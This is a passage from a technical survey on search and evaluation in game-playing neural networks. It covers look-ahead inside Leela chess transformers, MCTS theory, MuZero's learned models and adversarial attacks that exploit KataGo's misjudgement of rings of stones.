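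Puzzle accuracy rose by about one percentage point, while playing strength stayed the same or rose slightly. Luck could account for some of these small gains, because there was only one training run per setting and the best result came from a large set of trials. The network trained only on puzzle solutions improved its puzzle accuracy about three times as much but lost 258 Elo points. Miłosz and colleagues attribute the loss to training on a fixed set of outside positions instead of positions from the network's own games.

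In 71% of the puzzle positions the original network got wrong, it had ranked the solution second, and training with either penalty corrected 29% of these. Training corrected none of the 390 positions where the original network had given the solution a probability below 5%, because the method learns from sampled moves and can't reward a move it almost never tries. The improvement was therefore also limited to positions where the solution already had a probability of at least 5%.

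The value output often contained information that the policy had not used. In one puzzle, it scored a queen sacrifice as a certain win and every alternative at 62% or less, yet the policy ranked the sacrifice third. In five of the six corrected puzzles that Miłosz and colleagues show in detail, the original value output already favoured the winning move over the one played. Six selected examples can't establish how common this is, but in the tournament, one-move value play with Leela-CF was also 92 points stronger than its policy. Further training gave the policy less than a fifth of that advantage.

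### Where an evaluator acts

Networks trained to play without search differ more in when they use an evaluator than in whether they use one. An evaluator may help produce the training data, score the network's own moves during training, or choose moves in the finished player.

| Player | Making the data | Judging moves in training | Choosing moves in play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-value and state-value networks from Ruoss and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |
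| Cloning networks from Ruoss and colleagues and Mészáros and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| DiffuSearch | Yes | No | No |
| Leela-CF, one-move value play | Yes | No | Yes |
| Leela-CF, policy-only play | Yes | No | No |
| Network from Miłosz and colleagues | Yes, for the original network | Yes | No |
| Maia-3 | No | No | No |

Maia-3, also from Monroe and colleagues, uses the Chessformer design to predict people's moves. It learned from blitz games on Lichess and takes both players' ratings as input. It predicts 57.1% of moves correctly, more than an earlier program that used search. Maia-3 also has an output that predicts the result of the game. Training this output affects layers it shares with the policy, but Maia-3 doesn't use the output to choose moves. The people whose moves it learned to predict presumably evaluated positions when choosing them.

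All the players in the table that were designed to be strong relied on an evaluator at some stage of training. A comparison from Go gives a rough idea of how much the evaluator contributes. Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network, which learned from its own searches, was rated about 1,500 points above the original AlphaGo's, which learned from amateur games, though the newer network also had a better design.

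A network that plays without an evaluator no longer picks the move with the highest score, but it can still learn the evaluator's mistakes during training. In one puzzle from Miłosz and colleagues, the original value output gave a queen check an expected score of 71%, although the check only draws. After further training with their preferred penalty, the policy's probability of playing the check rose from 34% to 60%, so the finished network would play it without using an evaluator. This is the change one would expect if the policy had learned from a mistaken score, but it is a single case, and the researchers did not trace the change to the value output.

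## Whether the networks look ahead internally

In policy-only play, the network might still look ahead internally during its single forward pass. If so, turning off the tree search would remove only some of the look-ahead, and policy-only ratings would overstate how well a program plays without any.

A good policy network's strength has two possible explanations. The network may run a short search internally, working out a few continuations, evaluating the positions they lead to and picking the move with the best outcome. Or it may have learned patterns that extend over several moves, such as a knight sacrifice that opens a line for a rook, and recognise them in the current position. The network would contain traces of future moves in either case, because a pattern like the knight sacrifice includes the square where the rook will land, but only a search requires it to evaluate future positions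 and compare the results.

### Probes and interventions

A Leela transformer keeps a list of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares, and every layer updates them. Researchers use two methods to find out what the activations represent.

A probe is a small model trained to predict something, such as a future move, from a network's activations alone. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it. The probe may also have learned to work out the answer itself, so researchers train the same kind of probe on a network with random weights for comparison.

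In an intervention, researchers change some of a network's activations partway through a run and measure how the output changes. Activation patching replaces these activations with ones from a run on a slightly different position, and ablation sets them to zero. If the network then gives the correct move a much lower probability, the original activations were contributing to the choice of that move.

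### Future moves in a Leela network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, applied both methods to T82, the 15-layer Leela transformer from the Ruoss tournament. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles that each had a single winning move. They discarded puzzles that a smaller Leela network could solve, since these might not need look-ahead, and puzzles that T82 failed to solve. About 22,500 remained.

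In one of the puzzles, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and a rook moves to h4, giving checkmate. Jenner and colleagues count each side's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third. Their probe predicted the third move's destination from the first move's destination and the network's activations for the starting position. It was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a randomly initialised network.

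They then tested whether the network uses this information. The table gives the resulting drop in the log odds of the winning move, and what the same drop would mean for a move that started at a probability of 50%.

| Intervention | Drop in log odds | A 50% move falls to |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the third move's destination square at layer 10 | 1.88 on average | 13% |
| Patch whichever of the 61 unrelated squares has the largest effect | 0.55 on average | 37% |
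| Cut one attention link from the third move's destination to the first's | more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles | 18% or less |
| Cut the links leaving the third move's destination in heads that match the moving piece | at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles | 18% or less |

The single link in the third row belongs to one attention head in layer 12. Cutting it had a much larger effect than cutting that head's other 4,095 links together. The last row covers heads whose links follow the legal moves of a bishop, knight or rook. For a rook move to h4, the intervention stops the rook heads from passing on information about what a rook would attack from there. Jenner and colleagues ran this test only on puzzles whose solution continues beyond the third move.

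These results rule out a network that evaluates moves only by features of the current position. The network could still be using learned patterns that span several moves, since a detector for the knight sacrifice would also depend on the rook's future square. The result for the piece heads suggests something more general than memorised combinations, because the network appears to reuse what it learned about how a rook moves to compute what the rook could do after moving.

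The choice of puzzles limits how far the finding extends. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83% of them, compared with 47% of the original puzzles. In the selected puzzles, this reply usually captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker where the squares differed. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position, and they did not test whether it compares several lines, which they would call search.

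### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments on the same network to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the fifth move's destination affected the choice of first move in most types of puzzle. For the seventh move, the probe's accuracy was low but still better than on a random network, and Cruz puts the limit of the network's look-ahead near this move. The seven moves are four by the player and three by the opponent.

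The effect was strong when the opponent captured on the square the player had just moved to and the player then moved somewhere else, but weak when the player recaptured on the square of the opponent's last move. The layer 12 head from the earlier study responded to the first type of sequence whether it came at the start of the line or several moves later. The head could be part of a search procedure because it works at different points in a line, but its dependence on one type of capture sequence is what one would expect from a learned pattern.

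Cruz also tested whether the network considers alternative lines, using 609 puzzles in which it split its probability about evenly between two good first moves. Patching the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line. Cruz takes this as evidence that the network considers both lines and their consequences.

The network does seem to represent both lines, but it could produce this result without comparing them. Move probabilities must add up to 1, so weakening the case for one move raises the probability of the other. Two independent pattern detectors, each raising the probability of one move, would produce the same effect. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

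### Winning moves that later layers override

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) show in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that T82 often fails to play the winning move after finding it. One would expect it to play that move if it chose its moves by an internal search. They switched off all the layers after a given point and passed the activations straight to the policy output, which gives the move the network would choose if it stopped there.

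Policies read out this way get stronger with depth, but unevenly. In a tournament between them, the policy after layer 5 rated 993 and the one after layer 11 only 1,117. The last three layers raised the rating to 2,268. The ratings for the earlier layers probably understate what those layers have computed, since the network learned to produce a move only after its final layer.

In many puzzles, the network ranked the winning move first at some middle layer but not in its final output. Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and 23,601 hard puzzles that the network solved. They counted a puzzle as forgotten only if the network would find the rest of the solution once given the first move. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the full network solved 88.6%. The recovery rates they report imply that about 450 of the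 roughly 1,140 failures were forgotten puzzles.

Of the 8,648 forgotten solutions, 87% involve a sacrifice and 77% begin with a check. In 68% of cases, the network replaced the solution with a quiet move (neither a check nor a capture). Nearly half of the solutions end in checkmate, and about half of those take the player only two moves.

Some of these solutions may have reached the top by luck, because the readouts from early layers favour captures and checks, which are often right in puzzles. But 63% of the forgotten solutions were still the top choice just before the second half of the final layer, so the change often comes very late. The forgotten puzzles also showed signs of look-ahead. A probe found the third move's destination with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Another test used forgotten puzzles where patching had shown look-ahead and the solution was still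 the top choice after the second-to-last layer. In 30% of these, cutting the single link in layer 12 removed the solution from the top.

Sandmann and colleagues attribute the override to a learned preference for safe play. Using terms from an old version of Stockfish, they measured how strongly each layer favours moves that improve king safety or reduce the opponent's threats, and found that the late layers shift towards safety. They then added a fixed adjustment to the activations after layer 13 that made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. On the general set, the adjusted network solved 519 more puzzles but failed 129 that it had previously solved. Adjustments in random directions helped far less.

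The adjustment also solved 34% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. It therefore makes the network more aggressive in general, which helps in puzzles full of sacrifices. The recovery rate alone is thus not enough to show that the adjustment restored an answer the network had already worked out. In ordinary games, the final layer raises the policy's rating by about 600 points, from 1,670 to 2,268.

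A flaw in the training target does not cause the override either. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move 93% of its visits on average. They suggest that positions like these were too rare in training to correct a preference that is usually sound. The same pattern of forgotten solutions appeared in several other Leela networks, but Sandmann and colleagues tested its cause only in T82. Miłosz and colleagues conjecture that their further training without search corrects the same kind of override.

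The finding is evidence against a simple version of the view that the network searches internally. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the network on the positions after each move, its value output rated the winning move above the one played in 97% of forgotten puzzles. The policy's final choice is therefore not simply the move that leads to the position the network rates highest. Something in the network identifies the winning move, but the choice also depends on general preferences that can outweigh it.

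### Tracing a move through BT4

The studies of T82 examined particular squares and attention heads that the researchers had reason to think mattered. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead tried to trace the whole computation in BT4, the larger Leela network.

Lin and colleagues trained a simpler substitute for each part of each layer. It reproduces that part's output as a sum of features, with 16,384 available and about 30 active on each square. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as "an opposing knight is here" or "the opponent's rook defends this square". They then removed features one at a time, measured how much each removal changed a move's probability, and linked the most influential features into a diagram of how the network arrived at the move. The substitutes account for at least 60% of the variation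 in each part's output, so the diagrams leave out some of the network's computation.

In the main example, White can give checkmate at once by capturing the h7 pawn with the queen. BT4 gives this move 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%, so it would miss the mate in policy-only play. A program that looked one move ahead and checked the rules would find it.

Several features contributed to the correct move. Some indicated that a bishop on d3 protects h7, and the queen needs that protection to give mate there. Another marked the squares that Black's rook defends. When Lin and colleagues copied that feature onto h7, as if the rook defended the pawn, the probability of the mating move fell from 28.8% to 9.3%.

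White's own pawn on g2 plays no obvious part in the mate, but it greatly reduced the probability of the mating move. Removing the feature that detects the pawn raised that probability to 90.6%, about the same as taking the pawn off the board. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the network putting too much weight on defence. In their account, the pawn makes the queen appear protected and the position stable, which favours the more cautious move. But when they suppressed the feature that links the pawn to the queen's protection, the mating move's probability rose by only 3.6 percentage points, so most of the pawn's effect must arise in some other way.

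Lin and colleagues also compared the features that contributed to BT4's two most probable moves in many positions. On average, only 7% of the features that mattered for either move mattered for both, and the figure fell to 1.6% when the network strongly preferred one move. Removing a feature affected later features supporting the same move much more than those supporting the other. BT4 seems to compute its support for each move largely separately and combine the results near the output. This supports the simpler explanation of Cruz's result, in which strengthening one move lowers the other's probability without the network directly comparing their lines.

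The tracing also showed look-ahead. In a puzzle with the same knight sacrifice on g6 and rook mate on h4, features for the rook's attack were active on h4 and passed information to g6 in the last layer. This extends the earlier finding to a second network, but only in one selected example. The example shows that the future rook move contributes to the choice of the knight move, but not that BT4 evaluated the position after the mate or compared this line with another.

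### What fifteen layers allow

A transformer applies a fixed sequence of layers, so one pass can perform only a fixed number of sequential steps. T82 and BT4 each have 15 layers. In a tree search, each simulation depends on earlier ones, so running 400 simulations one after another applies about 6,000 layers in sequence. One pass therefore cannot reproduce such a search step by step.

The limit applies to the length of the chain, not the number of moves under consideration. A layer processes all 64 squares at once through many attention heads, so a network could follow several short lines in parallel. It could also learn shortcuts that cover two or three moves in a single layer, so the number of layers needed per move isn't fixed. In T82, information about the third move reaches the first move's square around layer 12, which leaves few layers to use the result for further look-ahead.

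BT4's results on checkmate puzzles fit a limit of this kind. Lin and colleagues report the following accuracy without tree search:

| Moves to checkmate | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% |
| 2 | 97.0% |
| 3 | 89.0% |
| 4 | 77.6% |
| 5 | 70.7% |

Accuracy falls steadily as combinations get longer, with no sudden drop. It is unclear from the table whether the network looks ahead or recognises patterns, because longer combinations are also rarer in training and harder to recognise. The 71% accuracy on five-move mates does not show that the network calculates all nine turns, since it may recognise the first move without the rest.

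A recurrent network applies the same layers repeatedly and carries its activations forward, so it can avoid the limit by running for more steps. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly worked out how such a network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto goals. The network stores planned moves in particular parts of its activations and extends the plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals. When a plan runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase the last few steps, so that another plan can take over.

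### Looking for an internal evaluator

The Sokoban network comes closest to an internal search guided by an internal evaluation. Without any built-in search, it learned to build plans, drop those that fail and try others. However, the negative values mark a path as blocked rather than estimate how good a completed plan would be, and the study does not describe a separate evaluator that ranks whole plans.

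None of the chess studies has found such an evaluator either. Jenner and colleagues traced information about a future move back to the present choice, but did not identify a component that scores the position it leads to. BT4 does have features that represent value, including two in the last layer that tend to become active on squares all over the board when the network's evaluation of the current position is very high or very low. These two appear too late in the network to guide a search through continuations. Lin and colleagues link them to the value of the current position, and there is no evidence that they score possible future positions.

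Policy-only play picks the move with the highest probability. Those probabilities are trained to match a tree search's visit counts, so they can favor moves that lead to good results without the network estimating each move's result separately.

A stronger test would give the network only the starting position and look for activations that represent the value of the position at the end of a possible line. Researchers would then raise that value for one line and see whether the network switches to that line's first move. The forgotten puzzles would be useful because the policy and value outputs favor different moves. Until such an experiment succeeds, the evidence supports short, learned look-ahead in some tactical positions, with patterns and general preferences also shaping the move.

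## How strongly search relies on the value estimate, and what happens when it is wrong

*Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (Grill, Altché and colleagues, 2020) shows how far the value estimates move AlphaZero's search away from the policy, and how this effect grows with the number of simulations.

### Search as a compromise between value and prior

Let y be a list of probabilities, one for each legal move. Grill and colleagues show that the shares of visits in AlphaZero's search approximate the y that maximises

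q·y − λ_N KL(p, y)

Here q holds the search's current average evaluation of each move. The term q·y is the average of these evaluations, weighted by the probability that y gives each move. If this were the only term, all the probability would go to the move with the highest evaluation.

KL(p, y) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the prior p and y. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen used the same measure to compare KataGo's policy with its search. The divergence grows without limit as y's probability for a move with a positive prior approaches zero, so every such move keeps some probability.

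The weight λ_N sets how much the divergence counts:

λ_N = c√N / (m + N)

N is the number of simulations so far, m is the number of legal moves and c is the constant from the selection rule. Once N is much larger than m, the weight is close to c/√N, so a search 100 times as long has a penalty about ten times weaker. In MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, c itself grows slowly, from 1.25 in short searches to about 5 at a million simulations, so the penalty still shrinks, but more slowly.

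The maximisation has an exact solution:

y(a) = λ_N p(a) / (α − q(a))

α is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) points out that α is also the selection score that all moves share when their visits match this solution. If one move scores higher than the rest, it gets the next simulation, and the extra visit lowers its score.

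Grill and colleagues prove that each simulation goes to the move where adding a visit would raise the objective fastest. If the evaluations stay fixed, each move's share of visits, calculated after adding one visit to every move's count, differs from the exact solution by at most (m − 1)/(m + N), where m is the number of legal moves and N is the number of simulations. With 30 legal moves and 800 simulations, that is at most 3.5 percentage points.

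### A worked example

Suppose there are two legal moves, A and B. A has a prior of 0.7 and an evaluation of 0.2, B has a prior of 0.3 and an evaluation of 0.5, and c is 1.

| Simulations | λ_N | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the prior) | | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.264 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.098 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

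At 1,000 simulations, α is 0.5102, so the formula gives A a 0.0316 × 0.7 / 0.3102 = 0.07 share of the visits and B the remaining 0.93. Applying the selection rule step by step with the same fixed evaluations gives B six of the first ten visits, close to the 0.58 in the table. In long searches, A's share is roughly 0.7 / (0.3√N), so it halves each time the number of simulations quadruples.

Suppose B's evaluation is wrong and its true value is 0. A player that sampled its move from the prior would expect a result of 0.14. If it sampled from the visit shares instead, it would expect 0.08 after 10 simulations and 0.01 after 1,000. A program that plays the most visited move already chooses B after 10 simulations, and further search only increases B's share of the visits.

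A stronger prior on A delays the mistake only briefly. If A's prior were 0.95, B would take the lead after about 32 simulations. With evaluations of 0.2 and 0.5, B would take the lead within about 40 simulations, however strongly the prior favored A.

This assumes that both moves have an evaluation from the start, but a real search has none for a move it hasn't visited. If B had a prior of 0.001 and the search counted unvisited moves as 0, as AlphaZero does, B would get its first visit only after about 42,000 simulations. A very low prior can therefore keep the search from visiting an overrated move, but it can also keep it from visiting the opponent's best reply.

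### How search revises its own evaluations

The formula treats q as fixed, but a real search updates it. Each visit to B evaluates another position further along, and B's q is the average of these evaluations. When a line reaches the end of the game, the score comes from the rules, so the network's errors don't affect that score.

Whether search corrects a mistake in the value output depends on how many positions share the mistake. Suppose the value output wrongly gives 0.5 to some of the positions after B, the search visits those first, and every other position after B correctly gets −0.3. B's average falls below A's 0.2 once B has about 1.6 times as many visits as there are wrong positions. B therefore needs two visits to correct one wrong evaluation and about 1,600 to correct a thousand. If the value output is wrong about every position within reach, the average never falls, and more search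 only adds visits to the wrong move.

Leela's search corrected a mistake this way in the endgame from Haque and colleagues. Once it had run enough simulations, it switched from a king move that only draws to the pawn move that wins.

### Look-ahead that lowers the quality of play

Researchers have known since the 1980s that looking further ahead can make decisions worse, an effect they call lookahead pathology. They first found it by running minimax search, which assumes the best reply at every turn, on artificial games whose final positions had unrelated values. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) reviews later explanations, which say the effect is strongest when positions offer many moves, when neighbouring positions have unrelated values and when the evaluation has few distinct levels. It is uncommon in real games, though researchers have found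 it in parts of chess and in variants of the board game Kalah.

Nguyen and Ramanujan tested whether Monte Carlo tree search can suffer from it too. They built artificial games in which every position is a win for one side. A player in a winning position always has at least one move that keeps the win, and each other move loses it with a fixed probability, which they call the critical rate. They drew the evaluations from the range that Stockfish gives to winning and losing chess positions, so the search had realistic but imperfect scores. They ran UCT, an older version of Monte Carlo tree search that has no policy network, on 500 games for each combination of settings.

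At a critical rate of 1, where any mistake loses, UCT chose the right first move less often as its search grew from 10 positions to 100,000, at every setting tested. At a rate of 0.9, the effect was clearest when the search spread its visits evenly over many moves, and at 0.5 it almost disappeared.

Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that search can get worse even when every evaluation is perfect, if the critical rate is 1 and the search explores evenly enough. Suppose each position has two moves. Directly after the first move, the proportion of positions won for the first player is 100 percentage points higher if the move was right than if it was wrong. One level deeper the difference is 50 points, then 25, and it keeps halving. A search that visits everything evenly spends most of its visits on the deepest levels, where the two proportions are nearly equal.

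The result is a reason for caution about averaging, but it is probably weak evidence about AlphaZero. The proof requires an exploration constant of about 8,500 for a search of 1,000 positions, although the experiments showed the effect at lower values. AlphaZero's search also follows a learned prior and concentrates on a few moves, and Nguyen and Ramanujan did not test a program that searches this way.

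Deep Stockfish searches indicated that 40% to 50% of sampled chess positions had a critical rate above 0.9. This measure ignores draws, so a move that turns a tiny advantage into a tiny disadvantage counts as losing a won game. The figure therefore probably exaggerates how unforgiving chess is.

Averaging can dilute a single correct evaluation as well as a single bad one. Earlier research had identified this weakness, and Nguyen and Ramanujan also describe it. In a shallow trap, the opponent can force a win within a few moves, but only by finding the right reply. Suppose a move allows 30 replies, of which 29 leave the player at 0.5 and one makes the player lose at once. After one visit to each reply, the average is still 0.45. The estimate becomes accurate only when the search concentrates on the losing reply, which takes longer if the policy gives that reply a low prior.

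### Search through a learned model

AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to work out the position after each move. MuZero learns to predict the effect of each move instead. One network converts the current position into a list of numbers, and a second predicts how that list changes after each move. The search runs entirely on these predictions, so it can be wrong about what a move leads to as well as how good the result is.

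In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained 80 MuZero agents on three single-player tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and playing the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards the learned model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards those actions earned. The errors grew with the length of the sequence. They were also larger for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose, since its training data contained few examples of them.

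To isolate the model's contribution, He and colleagues replaced the value network with random continuations played out inside the model. They tested this search with the learned prior and with a uniform prior, which treats all actions as equally likely. With the uniform prior, the search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the learned prior, it improved on the policy in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by much less than a search using the true rules. In Breakout, it never beat the policy alone.

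The complete MuZero agents, which kept their value networks, played much better with search than by drawing actions from their policies. The failures therefore come from using the model in a search that nothing guides. In Cart Pole, He and colleagues also found smaller errors along the paths the search explored when it used the learned prior. They conclude that the prior makes the search faster and also keeps it near actions for which the model is accurate.

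The penalty in Grill and colleagues' formula keeps the search close to the prior, which also keeps it close to familiar data. But the penalty weakens as the search grows, so a long search relies more on predictions about unfamiliar actions.

*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) reports that MuZero's performance in Go and Gomoku, where five stones in a row win, kept rising with the number of simulations. In the Atari game Pong it stayed the same, since the agent already achieved the best possible score. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, also Atari games, it fell once the search reached thousands of simulations.

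The paper suggests that accumulated errors in the predicted values caused the decline. In Go, the predictions were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so averaging over 15 or 30 successive positions reduced the error considerably. In Pong, they were consistently off in one direction, and averaging hardly helped. The paper doesn't report the same measurement for Breakout or Ms. Pacman, so its explanation of the decline in those two games is a conjecture.

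MuZero's search also lacks the correction that AlphaZero gets from the rules. In Gomoku, the search continued past the end of games and placed stones on occupied points, because the model does not mark where a game ends. The predicted values stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end, which may explain why these errors did little harm.

### Errors that self-play leaves in place

A program can play perfectly and still have a poor value network. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, trained AlphaZero on noughts and crosses, where they could check the value output against the true result of every legal position. With search, the program played optimally against a perfect opponent, but its value output was badly wrong about many positions. In some, it confidently predicted a loss when the player to move could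 win.

The errors were largest for positions that the program had rarely or never visited in training. Often the policy chose the winning move while the value output predicted a loss. AlphaZero's training objective does not require the two outputs to agree. Grupen and colleagues say that search hides these faults, and they suspect that similar ones explain the surprising defeats of larger programs. Noughts and crosses favours search, though, because even a short search reaches the end of the game.

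Self-play can leave such errors uncorrected, because positions that the search avoids never enter the training data. *Search-contempt* (2025) gives an example from chess in which the raw network scored a position at 0.004, almost exactly even, while search scored it at −0.82, close to a certain loss. The paper proposes a modified search that steers self-play games toward such positions.

Starting practice games from a wider range of positions also makes the value output more accurate. In experiments by Trudeau and Bowling, standard AlphaZero had an average squared value error of 0.244 over the positions in its 9×9 Go search trees. Their four versions with more varied starting positions had errors between 0.165 and 0.179, and won 64% to 67% of games against standard AlphaZero at the end of training. Better values probably contributed to those wins, but the versions also explored differently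 and produced more finished games, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy.

### An opponent trained to find the errors

The largest known failures of Go programs came from opponents trained to cause them. Wang and colleagues trained another program, the adversary, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. During its search, the adversary used KataGo's policy to predict KataGo's replies.

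The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search by tricking it into passing too early. The game then ended, and the computer scoring rules gave KataGo no credit for areas where the adversary still had stones. Wang and colleagues blocked the trick by forbidding KataGo to pass while it still had useful moves, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games.

They then trained a second adversary against the defended program. It leads KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. They call this the cyclic attack. The adversary used 600 simulations per move in these matches.

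| KataGo's simulations per move | Passing defence | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | No | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 simulations, KataGo is already far stronger than any human at ordinary Go, while the adversary loses to amateurs. Even with 10 million simulations per move, which take more than an hour on good consumer hardware, KataGo still lost most of its games against the adversary. The last two win rates come from only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be chance.

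For most of a game it went on to lose, KataGo put its chance of winning above 99%. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. Averaging can't help here, because the network misjudges the ring of stones in nearly every position the search reaches. KataGo still judged the decisive positions more accurately with more search.

The adversary's lead over undefended KataGo fell from about 620 Elo at 4,096 simulations to 160 at 10 million, or about 40 Elo for each doubling of KataGo's search. For ordinary play, Wang and colleagues had extrapolated a gain of 148 Elo per doubling in long searches, so each doubling helped against the adversary little more than a quarter as much.

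People can exploit the weakness too. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on the KGS server. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 simulations per move. The weakness isn't specific to one set of weights, since the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without further training.

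Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues had used a similar method on their own replica of AlphaZero in *Approximate Exploitability* (2020). Wang and colleagues report that this adversary won 90% of Go games against the replica without search and 65% when the replica used 800 simulations. The method failed in chess once the replica had trained for 100,000 steps. Timbers and colleagues think their adversary never found a first win to learn from, so the failure isn't good evidence that the chess program had no weakness.

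In Go, the replica lost by passing on a nearly full board. Its policy gave passing a very low prior, so the search tried it late. The value network then rated the position after the pass as a certain win, and the search gave the pass many visits. In one case, further search lowered the estimate to 0.23, where 0 is a loss and 1 is a win, but the pass already had so many visits that the program played it anyway.

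The last step happens because the search chooses a move by its visit count rather than its current evaluation. Grill and colleagues observe that visit counts respond slowly when the search discovers a good new move, and here they responded just as slowly when it discovered that a move was bad. Playing from the exact solution, which uses the latest evaluations, might have avoided the pass, though nobody tried it on this position. The loss also depended on the scoring rules, because human players would have removed the dead stones and counted the game as a win for the replica.

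### Defences against the cyclic attack

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with rings of stones, a share they later raised to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a KataGo network that used 32 simulations. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it began winning again.

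In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. One was nine rounds of training, in each of which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and then a new adversary trained against KataGo. The other replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer.

| Defended program | Type of attack | Simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
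|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic, retrained | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
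| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

Each defence worked well against attacks the program had already faced. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of games to the earlier adversaries when it used search. But it remained vulnerable to new versions of the same attack, which differ mainly in the size of the ring and the stones inside it. A person who understands one version can easily defend against the others.

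In the "gift" attack, which doesn't use a ring, the adversary gets KataGo to give up two stones in a position where a rule against repetition prevents KataGo from recapturing. This is odd because the input to KataGo's network includes the moves that this rule forbids. Like the separately trained cyclic attack, the gift attack became less effective when KataGo searched more.

The separately trained attack lost about 800 Elo when KataGo's search grew from 512 to 4,096 simulations. That is roughly 270 Elo per doubling, at least as much as search usually adds in Go. More search could therefore counter this attack, though it had helped little against the original one. Adversaries trained against short searches may often exploit errors that a longer search can correct.

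The vision transformer's losses are evidence that convolutional networks don't cause the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead, because a program that only plays itself may never learn how rings of stones die. Their transformer lost 2.5% of games at 512 simulations even to the original adversary, which had never trained against it. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a network combining the two designs on cyclic positions, and Tseng and colleagues describe it as more robust but still vulnerable. KataGo adopted transformers in August 2026, so these win rates don't describe its current networks, but switching designs alone probably didn't remove the weakness.

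### Who searches for the mistake

Edge instantiation requires a program's own search to pick an option because the evaluator overrates it. In the cyclic attack, most of the searching for errors happened while training the opponent. Wang and colleagues trained it to find positions that KataGo misjudges, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. KataGo chose the moves that built the ring, and its evaluator rated them favorably, but it took an opponent to steer the game there. KataGo predicts results much more accurately when it plays against itself.

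The AlphaZero replica's losing pass is closer to edge instantiation. The opponent created the position, and then the program's own search found a move whose score was far too high. The Go puzzles in which KataGo dropped a winning move after a longer search may be another case, and they involve no trained opponent. But Husna and Müller chose those puzzles for their difficulty and didn't trace the changes of move to overrated positions.

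In Go and chess, longer searches make a program stronger against ordinary opponents, which suggests that search does not regularly lead the program into evaluation errors on its own. One likely reason is that self-play tests the moves the search selects. When the evaluator overrates a position, the search tends to steer the program into it, the program loses the game, and training lowers the estimate. Errors survive more easily in positions that the program avoids in self-play, as in the chess example, or never reaches, as with the rings of stones.

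That protection depends on training the evaluator on real results. A network that is trained once and then used in much deeper searches than in training has had no chance to correct the errors that only the deeper search would find. KataGo's search still improves its play when it runs well beyond the 600 to 1,000 positions used in its early training. Unlike MuZero, KataGo searches with the game's exact rules.

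MuZero's decline in Breakout and Ms. Pacman is the best candidate for search itself making a program play worse, since these games have no opponent to set a trap. The search may have selected actions because the model overestimated their value, which would be edge instantiation, or the model's predictions may have become less accurate at greater depth, making the search's choices noisier. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

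## Search in other games, and strong play without it

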